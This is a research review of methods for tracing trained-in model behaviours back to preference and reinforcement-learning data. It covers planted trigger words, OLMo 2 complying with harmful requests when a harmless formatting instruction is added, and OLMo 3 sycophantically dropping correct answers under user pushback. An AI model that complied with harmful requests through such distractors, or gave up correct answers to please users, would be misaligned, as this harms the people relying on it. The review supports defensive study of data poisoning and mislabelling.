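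Nautiyal confined the planted errors to an early window of training so that an attribution method could find the cause. Sycophancy, by contrast, can be spread too thinly through preference data to filter out.

Nautiyal tested the behaviour on 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for QZXBT. Models from three training runs that differed only in random seed produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts.

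The retraining check comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which had the same bonus and eligibility rate but made the bonus available throughout training instead of only in an early window. Removing the boosted responses and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing an equal number of other responses at random did not change the share.

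With 20 prompts, those drops amount to seven, three and six prompts. A drop of three prompts could be luck, but the share fell in every run. In the first run, the model still produced the word on about 65% of the test prompts after the removal. Nautiyal attributes this to the warm-up, so the bonus strengthened a habit that supervised training had started. These runs predate Nautiyal's checks for faulty training, which later found one run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt.

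Removing a response from reinforcement learning also has wider effects than removing a labelled pair. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that the removal alters the model, which then generates different responses, so the later training data change too.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate this longer chain of effects. In simulations of two walking robots, they compared attribution scores with the results of retraining over two rounds. TracIn's scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at 0.055 and 0.138. Following each example's effect through later parameter updates raised the correlations to 0.191 and 0.218, and also accounting for changes in the later data added almost nothing. Nautiyal tested no method that follows effects in this way, so his results do not rule out that such a method would do better.

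### Ranking by gradient size alone

Nautiyal first recorded a single gradient for each training step and compared it with a target, the gradient of producing QZXBT. One of the scores was GAS, a version of TracIn that divides every gradient by its length. As a control, he ranked the steps by the size of their gradients, without using a target.

The table shows precision when each method flags as many responses as there were planted errors, about 1,400 to 1,500 out of 16,000. The right half covers only the first 200 steps.

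| Ranking | All steps: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | First 200 steps: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 | 0.482 | 0.458 | 0.441 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 | 0.472 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| Guessing | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

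Over all steps, gradient size alone did better than every targeted method in two of the three runs. Within the first 200 steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The scores identified the period when the bonus was active, but not which responses in that period received it.

Picking responses at random from the first 200 steps would have given precisions of 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432, higher than any method in the left half of the table. A developer would not know in advance to pick from those steps, but the comparison shows that the scores held no useful information beyond timing.

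Attribution failed within the window because of the experiment's design. All 16 responses in a step shared one gradient, so no method could rank one above another. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached a precision of only 0.582, 0.572 and 0.551. The right half of the table is therefore not evidence that attribution would fail if each response had its own gradient.

Nautiyal also included a baseline modelled on *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which scores responses within a single round of training. The baseline scored zero over all steps because it covered only late responses, hundreds of steps after the bonus had ended.

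### How the bonus enlarges the gradients

If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update when there are only two possible rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ responses receive the higher one, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

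where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the responses with the higher reward, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average over the others. In a group of four, the factor in front is 0 when no response or every response receives the higher reward, 0.43 when one or three do, and 0.5 when two do. The size of the bonus cancels out, so 1 point would have the same effect as 8.

If all four responses in a group would earn the same reward without the bonus, the group has no effect on the model. When only some of them receive the bonus, the group produces a gradient of ordinary size. In run 1, about 47% of the responses in the window were boosted, so if the boosts were independent, about 87% of the groups contained both boosted and unboosted responses. The planted rewards thus enlarged the gradients at exactly the steps where Nautiyal had planted them, and would have done so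 whatever behaviour the bonus rewarded.

GAS is supposed to prevent large gradients from dominating the scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) developed it in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* for the opposite problem, in which planted examples have unusually small gradients. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as airplanes, to 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes. Standard influence scores failed to identify the zeros once the network had fitted them. Dividing each gradient by its length improved average precision by up to 25 times.

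In Nautiyal's step-level test, however, GAS and a plain dot product had the same precision to three decimal places, probably because dividing by length evens out large and small gradients but cannot help with a step that has no gradient. Steps that changed the model still contrast with steps that did not.

Gradient size also explains some of the success in older tests with planted errors. To find mislabelled images, Garima and colleagues ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, which under TracIn is a weighted sum of the image's squared gradient lengths. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, although the method used no separate target behaviour.

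The base rates point to another difficulty, which Nautiyal does not discuss. Only half of the responses were eligible for the bonus, yet 47% of all responses received it in run 1, so about 94% of responses in the window must have contained QZXBT. If responses in a group were independent, all four contained the word in about 79% of groups in run 1 and about 56% in run 3.

In those groups, only the random choice of eligible responses determined which ones received the bonus. The update favoured some responses containing QZXBT over others that also contained it, which on average does not make the word more common. Many of the planted errors therefore resembled random flips and probably taught the model little about the trigger. Scoring a method by how many boosted responses it finds counts these errors along with the ones that taught the model more.

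### Fluency as a rival explanation

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs did not include the text, so he generated new responses from the model saved at step 100. The model had never trained on these responses, and none had received a bonus. He tested whether a score could distinguish responses containing QZXBT from those without it in the same group. This is a different task from finding the responses that taught the model the word.

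By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, and the model assigned a lower probability to responses without it. The average log-probability of the tokens in a response, a simple measure of fluency, could therefore separate responses with QZXBT from those without it, without using any gradients.

In run 3, fluency had an AUROC of 0.724 within groups, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. On the models from all three runs, fluency did at least as well as every gradient score that Nautiyal computed on the same responses. The same problem could arise with a model that has learned to favour long answers. The model would give long answers the highest probability, so an attribution score that was tracking probability could appear to detect length.

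To remove this effect, Nautiyal subtracted the part of each score that a linear function of fluency could predict. He also changed the target to the difference between two gradients, one for a sentence containing the trigger and one for the same sentence with the trigger replaced by a neutral word. He generated a second set of responses for two of the models.

| Run | Set of responses | AUROC of GAS | AUROC of gradient size |
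|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | Second | 0.446 | 0.667 |
| 2 | First | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | Second | 0.526 | 0.581 |
| 3 | First | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Before the experiment, Nautiyal decided that GAS would count as successful only if it clearly beat both guessing and gradient size. It did not meet this standard in any of the three runs. In run 2 it came close on the first set of responses, but gradient size did better on the second set.

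### Differences between runs and between sets of responses

Nautiyal concludes that the choice of responses alone can reverse the result, and that attribution results from a single reinforcement learning run are unreliable. He is right to distrust single runs, but judging by his numbers, the training runs themselves also seem to have differed.

For the first set of responses in run 2, the 95% interval around GAS's AUROC was 0.548 to 0.700, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the second set was equally precise, the drop from 0.624 to 0.526 is less than two standard errors of the difference and could be sampling error, which more responses per model would reduce. The gap between runs 1 and 3 on the first sets, 0.486 against 0.629, is almost three standard errors of the difference. More responses would not remove that gap if GAS works better on one trained model than on another.

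*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates two sources of noise in a retraining check. Training the same model twice on the same data can give different behaviour, and computing the attribution scores twice can give different scores. Researchers commonly average several sets of scores, which reduces the second kind of noise but not the first. *f-INE* (2025) reports that current influence scores are extremely sensitive to random seeds and other random variation in training.

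Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by predicting how the training data affect the whole distribution of outputs over many runs, rather than the output of a single run. This suits experimenters who can train a model repeatedly, but a developer usually has one model with one confident error. If that error appears in only some runs on the same data, the data are only part of its cause. A single retraining run can therefore mislead, so a fair check needs several runs with the suspected examples and several without them.

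### The signal in the trigger tokens

In all three runs, Nautiyal isolated the gradient of the QZXBT tokens and used cosine similarity to compare it with two targets. The in-context target came from QZXBT in the model's own responses, and the constructed target came from a reply that he began with the word.

| Run | In-context target | Constructed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
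| 3 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

The similarities with the in-context target are small but well above the noise of about 0.004 from compressing the gradients. The signal probably disappears in the gradient of a whole response because the trigger makes up only a few of the response's tokens.

The constructed target failed even though it contained the same word. Jiao and colleagues found almost the reverse when they searched for unsafe training data, as reference responses made much better targets than the model's own. Both results would make sense if a target works best when it resembles the training examples, because in reinforcement learning the model writes those examples itself. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

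The token-level result is far from a working attribution method. It compares gradients for the same word in similar contexts, so some agreement is unsurprising, and Nautiyal did not use the scores to choose responses to remove before retraining. He also acknowledges that searching the text for QZXBT and checking the advantages would find nearly all the planted errors. The method may not work for the behaviours that preference labels are most likely to distort, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, because they have no single token to isolate.

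### Other side effects of planting

Planting a behaviour can also leave traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned to have unusual properties, such as false beliefs about baking. The difference in activations before and after fine-tuning revealed the subject of the training data, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Nautiyal's warm-up might leave similar traces because it is also narrow, with ten examples of a single association.

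Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. They found that the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In another set of models, planting biases in medical reasoning changed the original model less with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. That is mildly encouraging for tests on preference labels, though both papers studied tools for inspecting a model's internals, not attribution scores.

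### Nautiyal's checklist

From these problems Nautiyal drew up a list of checks for attribution in reinforcement learning:

1. Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size that uses no target.
2. Before setting a standard for success, calculate the best score that the design allows.
3. Use the gradient of the whole model, or at least confirm that it covers the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
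4. Build the target from the behaviour as it occurs in real responses.
5. Compare the method with a ranking by fluency, and adjust for fluency in the results.
6. Repeat the test over several training runs and several sets of responses.

The third check comes from a mistake in an earlier version of Nautiyal's code, which kept only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and left out the trigger tokens. The code ran normally, but its results gave no information about attribution.

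The evidence behind the list comes from one researcher, one small model and one artificial trigger. Nautiyal also notes that the link between planted rewards and gradient size depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation and may not hold for DPO.

The list is still useful for judging tests on preference labels. In the reward-model experiments by Min and colleagues, the self-confidence baseline ranks pairs by $\sigma(-m)$, the same factor that scales each pair's gradient. Influence did much better than this baseline, so gradient size is unlikely to account for most of their result, although a direct control would settle this.

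Developers have reason to run these controls because some training methods already use attribution scores. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that estimates each response's influence during reinforcement learning and discards responses with a negative score. Such a filter could improve a model just by removing noisy or redundant responses, so better performance after filtering would not show that the scores can identify which responses taught the model a particular behaviour.

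## Mislabelled pairs nobody planted: harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Nautiyal could have found most of his planted errors by searching the text for one nonsense word. A developer investigating a released model has no such word and no record of which labels are wrong. Working under these conditions, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the research institute AllenAI, had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests. They traced this to preference pairs that nobody had deliberately corrupted, then changed those pairs and retrained the model to see whether the behaviour went away.

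Such a check requires the preference data, the training code and the model from before DPO. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because, by their account, it is the only recent, competitive family of open models that comes with all three.

### A harmless instruction that triggers compliance

AllenAI trained OLMo 2 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly all the harmful requests in the tests. After DPO, it still refused most of them on their own, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri call this instruction a distractor. Ordinary users routinely add distractors, but standard safety tests don't include them and so miss the problem.

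To measure the behaviour, the researchers took 120 harmful requests with distractors from a public collection of real conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100, and responses that scored above 50 counted as harmful. The rate of harmful responses was 7.63% for the DPO model and 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of 500 responses.

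The 7.63% average may come from a few requests with which the model complies almost every time, rather than from occasional lapses across many requests. In one example, the model never complied with the bare request but complied in 95% of its responses once the distractor was added. About ten such requests among the 120 would produce the whole average.

### Comparing activations

The method is a form of activation similarity. It first describes the behaviour as a difference between two responses to the same prompt $x$, the harmful response $y_1$ that the model gives after DPO and the refusal $y_0$ that it gave before. The researchers feed both responses to the model from before DPO, average its activations at one layer over the tokens of each response, and subtract:

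$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(x, y_1) - \bar{a}(x, y_0)$$

They describe each preference pair in the same way, with $x'$ for its prompt:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar{a}(x', y_c) - \bar{a}(x', y_r)$$

The attribution score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the harmful response differs from the refusal.

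A simplified case shows why this might reveal the effect of training. Suppose the margin of a pair were a linear function of the averaged activations, $m = w^\top v_{\text{pair}}$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ would then be $-\sigma(-m)\,v_{\text{pair}}$. Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the factor in front, so comparing activations would give the same ranking as comparing gradients, apart from the sign. A real language model is not linear and DPO changes all of its layers, so the match is only approximate. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly shows that simple attribution methods of this type are first-order approximations of a method based on influence functions.

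The activations also come from a model that has not yet trained on the preference pairs. Once the model fits a pair, the pair's gradient shrinks almost to nothing, but its activation difference in the earlier model stays the same.

To build the target, Xiao and Aranguri had xAI's language model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that drew harmful responses only from the model after DPO, and only with a distractor, and averaged their behaviour vectors into a single probing vector. When they added this vector, scaled by two, to the pre-DPO model's activations, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a distractor and hardly changed on requests without one. The vector therefore captured the trigger as well as the harmfulness.

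The 150 requests were separate from the 120 that the researchers used to measure the result. There was still a small overlap, because they also used the 120 to pick the best of 11 layers for the vector. Min and colleagues, by contrast, used the same validation pairs as both target and test.

### Finding a behaviour without specifying it first

The same comparison can show what DPO taught a model without anyone first choosing a behaviour to investigate. Xiao and Aranguri drew 350 real prompts and 350 preference pairs at random and computed the similarity between every prompt's behaviour vector and every pair's vector, this time using all layers. A clustering algorithm then reordered the grid to group similar prompts together and similar pairs together. A block of high similarity marks a group of prompts on which the model changed in the direction that a group of pairs pushed it.

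One block linked short greetings to pairs that favoured longer replies, and another linked various prompts to pairs that favoured bold text. Direct measurements confirmed both changes. After DPO, replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34, and bold markers per response rose from an average of 1.1 to 6.1. A third block contained harmful requests that the model had begun to obey, along with pairs whose labels favoured compliance. The researchers found the same groups when they repeated the procedure on new random samples.

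They also tried it on OLMo 3, AllenAI's next family of models, and found a group of harmful role-play requests. Before DPO, 39.3% of responses to these requests were harmful, compared with 70.0% after.

The paper presents the distractor behaviour as a discovery of this procedure. But *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, says the researchers first noticed the behaviour because the requests in the conversation data shared an unusual format. They do not claim that clustering alone would find it again, since the relevant blocks also contain other harmful requests. A person still has to read each block and decide whether it is concerning.

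### How the labels came to favour compliance

For each prompt, AllenAI collected responses from several of 20 language models and had GPT-4o, rather than human labellers, grade them against a rubric. The response with the highest grade became the chosen one, and a random response from the rest became the rejected one. If the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, the pair trained OLMo 2 to comply. GPT-4o probably graded compliance higher where the rubric rewarded following the prompt's instructions, since a refusal follows none of them.

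The pairs at the top of the ranking have this form. Their prompts often include detailed instructions about tone and format, which may explain why a formatting instruction became the trigger. The pairs at the bottom are the reverse, with a refusal chosen over a compliant response, so the dataset trained the model both to comply and to refuse.

It is not always obvious which of these labels are wrong. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In one of the five lowest-ranked, the chosen response refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Some developers would want their model to write both the poem and the review. Many of these labels are therefore wrong only relative to a policy on what the model should refuse, unlike planted errors, which are wrong by construction.

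### Removing and reversing the top-ranked pairs

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with two others. For the first, LESS, they used the same 150 requests as the target, each with the harmful response marked as chosen. They computed gradients for a small set of added parameters that had been trained on 5% of the data. For the second, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses in every pair, and they ranked the pairs by the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. This LLM judge has no access to the model's internals and no target behaviour, so it serves as a simple baseline, as a length rule could have done in the tests by Min and colleagues.

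They removed the top-ranked pairs or reversed their labels, and reran DPO in full each time. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each run; with unmodified data, it was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Removed: 3,000 | Removed: 12,000 | Removed: 30,000 | Reversed: 3,000 | Reversed: 12,000 | Reversed: 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
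| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

The probing vector gave the best results with 30,000 pairs, where removing its top pairs cut the rate by 63% and reversing them cut it by 78%. It was the worst of the three targeted methods with 3,000 removals, and far behind LESS with 12,000 reversals.

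For a developer who wants to find the responsible pairs, the results for small sets matter more. Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the LLM judge, or 0.8% of the data, more than halved the rate. A version of the judge that also rated how well each response followed instructions lowered the rate to 3.17%, close to the probing vector's result with ten times as many removals. The paper describes this version as generally worse than rating toxicity alone, but it did better in three of the six comparisons.

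With LESS, removing 30,000 pairs left more harmful compliance than removing 12,000, although the larger set contains the smaller one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local effects, which become unreliable for pairs unlike the target, while activations capture a similarity in meaning that stays reliable across large sets. This explanation seems incomplete, because on its own it would imply that the extra 18,000 pairs had been suppressing harmful compliance. Reversing them should then have raised the rate even more than removing them did, but the rate was 2.5% after both 12,000 and 30,000 reversals.

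Reversing 3,000 labels achieved less than removing the same pairs under all three targeted methods, which is also odd. Early in training, reversal should have about twice the effect of removal, because it takes away a pair's push on the model and adds an equal push the other way. The researchers suggest that a small number of corrected labels cannot overcome the noise in the rest. That might explain why reversal had a weak effect, but not why it did worse than removal.

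### What the random controls show

Reversing 30,000 labels at random lowered the rate of harmful responses from 7.63% to 4.96%, which is 45% of the drop from the targeted reversals. The 78% reduction from targeted reversal therefore overstates how much the ranking contributed. Choosing the pairs by the probing vector lowered the rate to 1.66%, about two thirds below the rate after random reversal. The result for targeted removal overstates the ranking's contribution by less, because removing 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate only to 6.67%.

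Random reversal probably works by weakening DPO as a whole. The 30,000 pairs are 7.9% of the dataset, so reversing them reduces the average push on the model to 1 − 2 × 0.079, or 84%, of its usual strength. If 0.1% of responses were harmful before DPO, and the log-odds of a harmful response rose only 84% as much as in ordinary training, the final rate would be about 3.9%, which is low enough to explain the whole measured drop.

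Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fit this explanation. DPO raised the model's accuracy from 53.8% to 72.5%, and losing 16% of that gain would leave 69.5%. Accuracy was 68.5% with random reversals (standard error 1.3 points) and 68.2% with reversals targeted by the probing vector. Reversing wrong labels on harmful requests should not make a model worse at mathematics, so many of the 30,000 pairs were probably ordinary pairs with correct labels.

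The random removals show roughly how much the rate varies from one training run to the next. Removing a few per cent of the data at random should change little, but the three results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The standard deviation across these three runs and the unmodified run is 0.7 points, about a tenth of the rate. The published 95% intervals are much narrower, at most half a point either way, because they do not cover differences between runs. Xiao and Aranguri report no repeated runs. The gap between the probing vector (2.86%) and the LLM judge (3.61%) at 30,000 removals could therefore be chance, but both rates are too far below those for random removal for chance to explain the difference.

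### Cost and side effects

Ranking all the pairs with the probing vector took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the LLM judge cost $500.

These figures exclude the cost of building the probing vector. To select the 150 requests, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of the 8,000 prompts, with and without a distractor, from the model before and after DPO. GPT-5-mini had to rate all 3.2 million responses, which would cost about $2,100 at the price per response implied by the LLM judge's ranking. LESS shares this cost because it used the same requests, but the judge's ranking doesn't need them. For a single investigation, the judge may well be the cheapest of the three methods, and the probing vector becomes economical only when a developer already has examples of the behaviour.

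Removing 30,000 pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or on IFEval, a test of instruction following. On XSTest, refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2% when the removed pairs were selected with the probing vector, but they also rose to 8.8% when the pairs were selected at random. Reversing 30,000 labels raised the refusal rate to 11.2% with the probing vector and 10.8% with random selection. The rate before DPO was 14.4%, so weaker DPO could explain part of this increase too.

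### Removing whole source models

Each response came from a known language model, so Xiao and Aranguri could also trace which models had supplied the harmful ones. They calculated the share of each model's chosen responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. The share for InternLM-2.5-20B, an open model, was 1.87%, compared with an average of 0.79%. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares and trained again.

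They did this for each ranking and for a variant of their method that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors instead of their average. The second column counts only pairs whose chosen response came from one of the four models. The total number removed was larger, because pairs were also removed if their rejected response came from one of these models.

| Ranking used to pick the models | Pairs with a chosen response from them | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
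|---|---|---|---|
| Closest behaviour vector | 92,622 (24%) | 1.17% | 74.2% |
| Probing vector | 99,004 (26%) | 2.33% | 72.1% |
| LLM judge | 32,099 (8%) | 3.03% | 72.9% |
| LESS | 49,159 (13%) | 3.28% | 70.3% |

The best result, a reduction of 85%, is larger than any achieved by removing or reversing individual pairs. But this approach also discarded at least a quarter of the dataset, and the researchers ran no control that removed four models at random. Accuracy in mathematics held up, however, so the smaller dataset did not simply weaken DPO.

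The LLM judge's ranking and the probing vector's ranking each identified four models, with none in common, but removing either group cut the rate of harmful compliance by more than half. It therefore had no single source. A developer who had tried removing only one group could have wrongly concluded that only those four models contributed to harmful compliance.

### What retraining proves without a record of errors

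When experimenters plant errors, they can count how many corrupted pairs a method found and how many sound ones it flagged by mistake. Nobody planted the errors in OLMo 2's preference data, so they cannot make these counts or calculate AUROC or precision. They can instead remove the selected pairs and retrain the model. If harmful compliance falls much further than it does after removing the same number of random pairs, the selected set as a whole contributed to it.

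That conclusion applies to the set as a whole, not to each pair in it. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 pairs were responsible, retraining would give much the same result as if all of them were. The judge's success with 3,000 removals and the loss of mathematical ability after reversal both suggest that many of the 30,000 pairs had nothing to do with harmful compliance. To estimate the share of wrong labels, someone would have to read a random sample of the selected pairs, as in the survey of Anthropic's data, where 47 of the top 100 labels were judged wrong. Xiao and Aranguri describe a consistent pattern among the top-ranked pairs but don't report how many were mislabelled.

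Retraining also cannot show that the search was complete. The model almost never gave harmful responses in these tests before DPO, but after retraining without the top 30,000 pairs it still gave them 2.86% of the time. It must have learned this from the remaining 348,341 pairs. Some of these may be mislabelled pairs that ranked too low. Others may be correctly labelled pairs that reward following format instructions in general, and searching further for wrong labels would not remove their effect.

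In their trigger experiment, Li and colleagues cut a planted behaviour by 93% by removing 500 records, a tenth of the data. The two results come from different kinds of training, but the planted behaviour had a known and limited cause, which the natural behaviour probably lacks.

### Pruning preferences without a target behaviour

A retraining check is even harder to interpret when it shows no effect. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 human preferences between short summaries, leaving the labels unchanged. They then removed the pairs that influence scores marked as most harmful to average performance, and trained again. Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, a 1.5% gain in accuracy over the full dataset. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the sampling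 error of a single accuracy measurement is about 1.5 points.

Removal by influence score beat random removal at 10%. Gradient similarity was no better than chance at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence at finding helpful ones. When the researchers removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked most helpful, the reward model's accuracy fell to chance, compared with about 56% when they used influence scores. They speculate that the Hessian matters for harmful pairs because it separates surprising errors from ordinary noise.

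Influence may have found the wrong labels despite the small gain. Shen and colleagues found that flipping up to 30% of labels at random barely changed a reward model's accuracy, so even a perfect detector might have produced little improvement. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also discarded the original posts to save computation, so their reward model scored summaries without access to the text being summarised. Attribution had a much better chance of showing an effect in Xiao and Aranguri's work, where thousands of pairs encouraged the specific behaviour they wanted to remove.

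### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Xiao and Aranguri argue that OLMo 2 is a more realistic test than a model with a planted behaviour. They rely on *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, in which narrow training left readable traces in the models' activations. An AI agent that could see the traces identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent without them, even with ten times as many questions.

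Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. When all the training examples share a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. When they cancelled the part of the activations that carried the theme, the loss rose on the training examples, and in two of three models it fell on ordinary text. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, but it sometimes made the models learn the planted facts less well.

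This criticism applies most directly to tools that compare a model's activations before and after training. Minder and colleagues did not test attribution methods, which rank training examples. Planted examples probably give these methods a similar advantage, because they tend to have a feature in common. All of the length errors that Min and colleagues planted favoured the longer reply, so the gradients of those pairs probably pointed in similar directions. The OLMo 2 pairs, by contrast, made up a small part of a broad dataset, and other pairs trained the model to do the opposite.

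In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran both a planted and a natural test of the same kinds of method. For the planted test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples by each method and retrained. The rate fell to 13.9% with random removal, 6.1% with a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method, 2.7% with a linear classifier trained on activations, and 0% with an LLM judge.

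The natural test covered seven behaviours that OLMo 3 showed after supervised fine-tuning, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed the tenth of 25,000 training examples that each method ranked highest. On most behaviours, no method beat random removal. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which is close to the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri studied. Xiao and Aranguri's success with OLMo 2 may therefore be due as much to that behaviour being unusually easy to trace as to a good method.

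The comparison is limited because Rosser and Lee used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs and, to save computation, trained a small set of added parameters on about 1% of the original data. They also suspect that most of the seven behaviours already existed in the model and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours. If they are right, the data contained no small set of responsible examples for the methods to miss.

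Preference data can pose the same difficulty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs with a similar method only slightly reduced sycophancy in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces that behaviour to a signal spread across the preference data.

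## Sycophancy without identifiable bad examples: OLMo 3

After DPO, OLMo 3 gives up correct answers much more often when a user objects, but nobody has found preference pairs that teach it to do so. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues argue that the cause is which language models wrote the responses, and that its effect is spread so thinly over the data that no pair stands out. Part of their evidence is that attribution failed to find such pairs, but it could also fail because the method cannot detect the behaviour.

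### Giving up a correct answer

Blank and colleagues measure sycophantic agreement in two-turn conversations. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the user then objects, for instance, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct first answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections that did not suggest another answer.

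For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. After DPO, the rate was 0% for one wording of the objection and 92% for another.

The model always gave its most probable answer, so the rate counts a slight preference for the wrong answer the same as a strong one. A small shift across many conversations could double the rate without making the model confidently wrong in any of them.

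Six further objections named a particular wrong answer. The model gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. The model was therefore already sycophantic before DPO, and DPO made it give in more often to objections that did not name an answer.

This may explain why other tests show a much smaller change. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the same model in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, and the model's scores rose by only 2 to 4 points with DPO. SycEval, the benchmark closest to the MMLU test, also counts correct answers that the model abandons, but its rebuttals become more elaborate and eventually cite sources. The rate on SycEval was already 60.5% before DPO and rose to 63.8%.

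### Where the responses came from

AllenAI's preference data for OLMo 3 contain about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the open model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the stronger model usually giving the better answer. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

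Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on each of the two large parts separately. The rate was 38.1% with the delta-learning pairs and 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs. When they tested the two Qwen models themselves, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time.

The mathematics of DPO suggests how this difference could reach the trained model. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Predicting the label then amounts to guessing which response came from $C$, and the reward that does this best is

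$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the response. Under DPO, the language model that corresponds to this reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained model favours whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, even if $C$ seldom writes it. This could explain how OLMo 3 became more sycophantic than either Qwen model.

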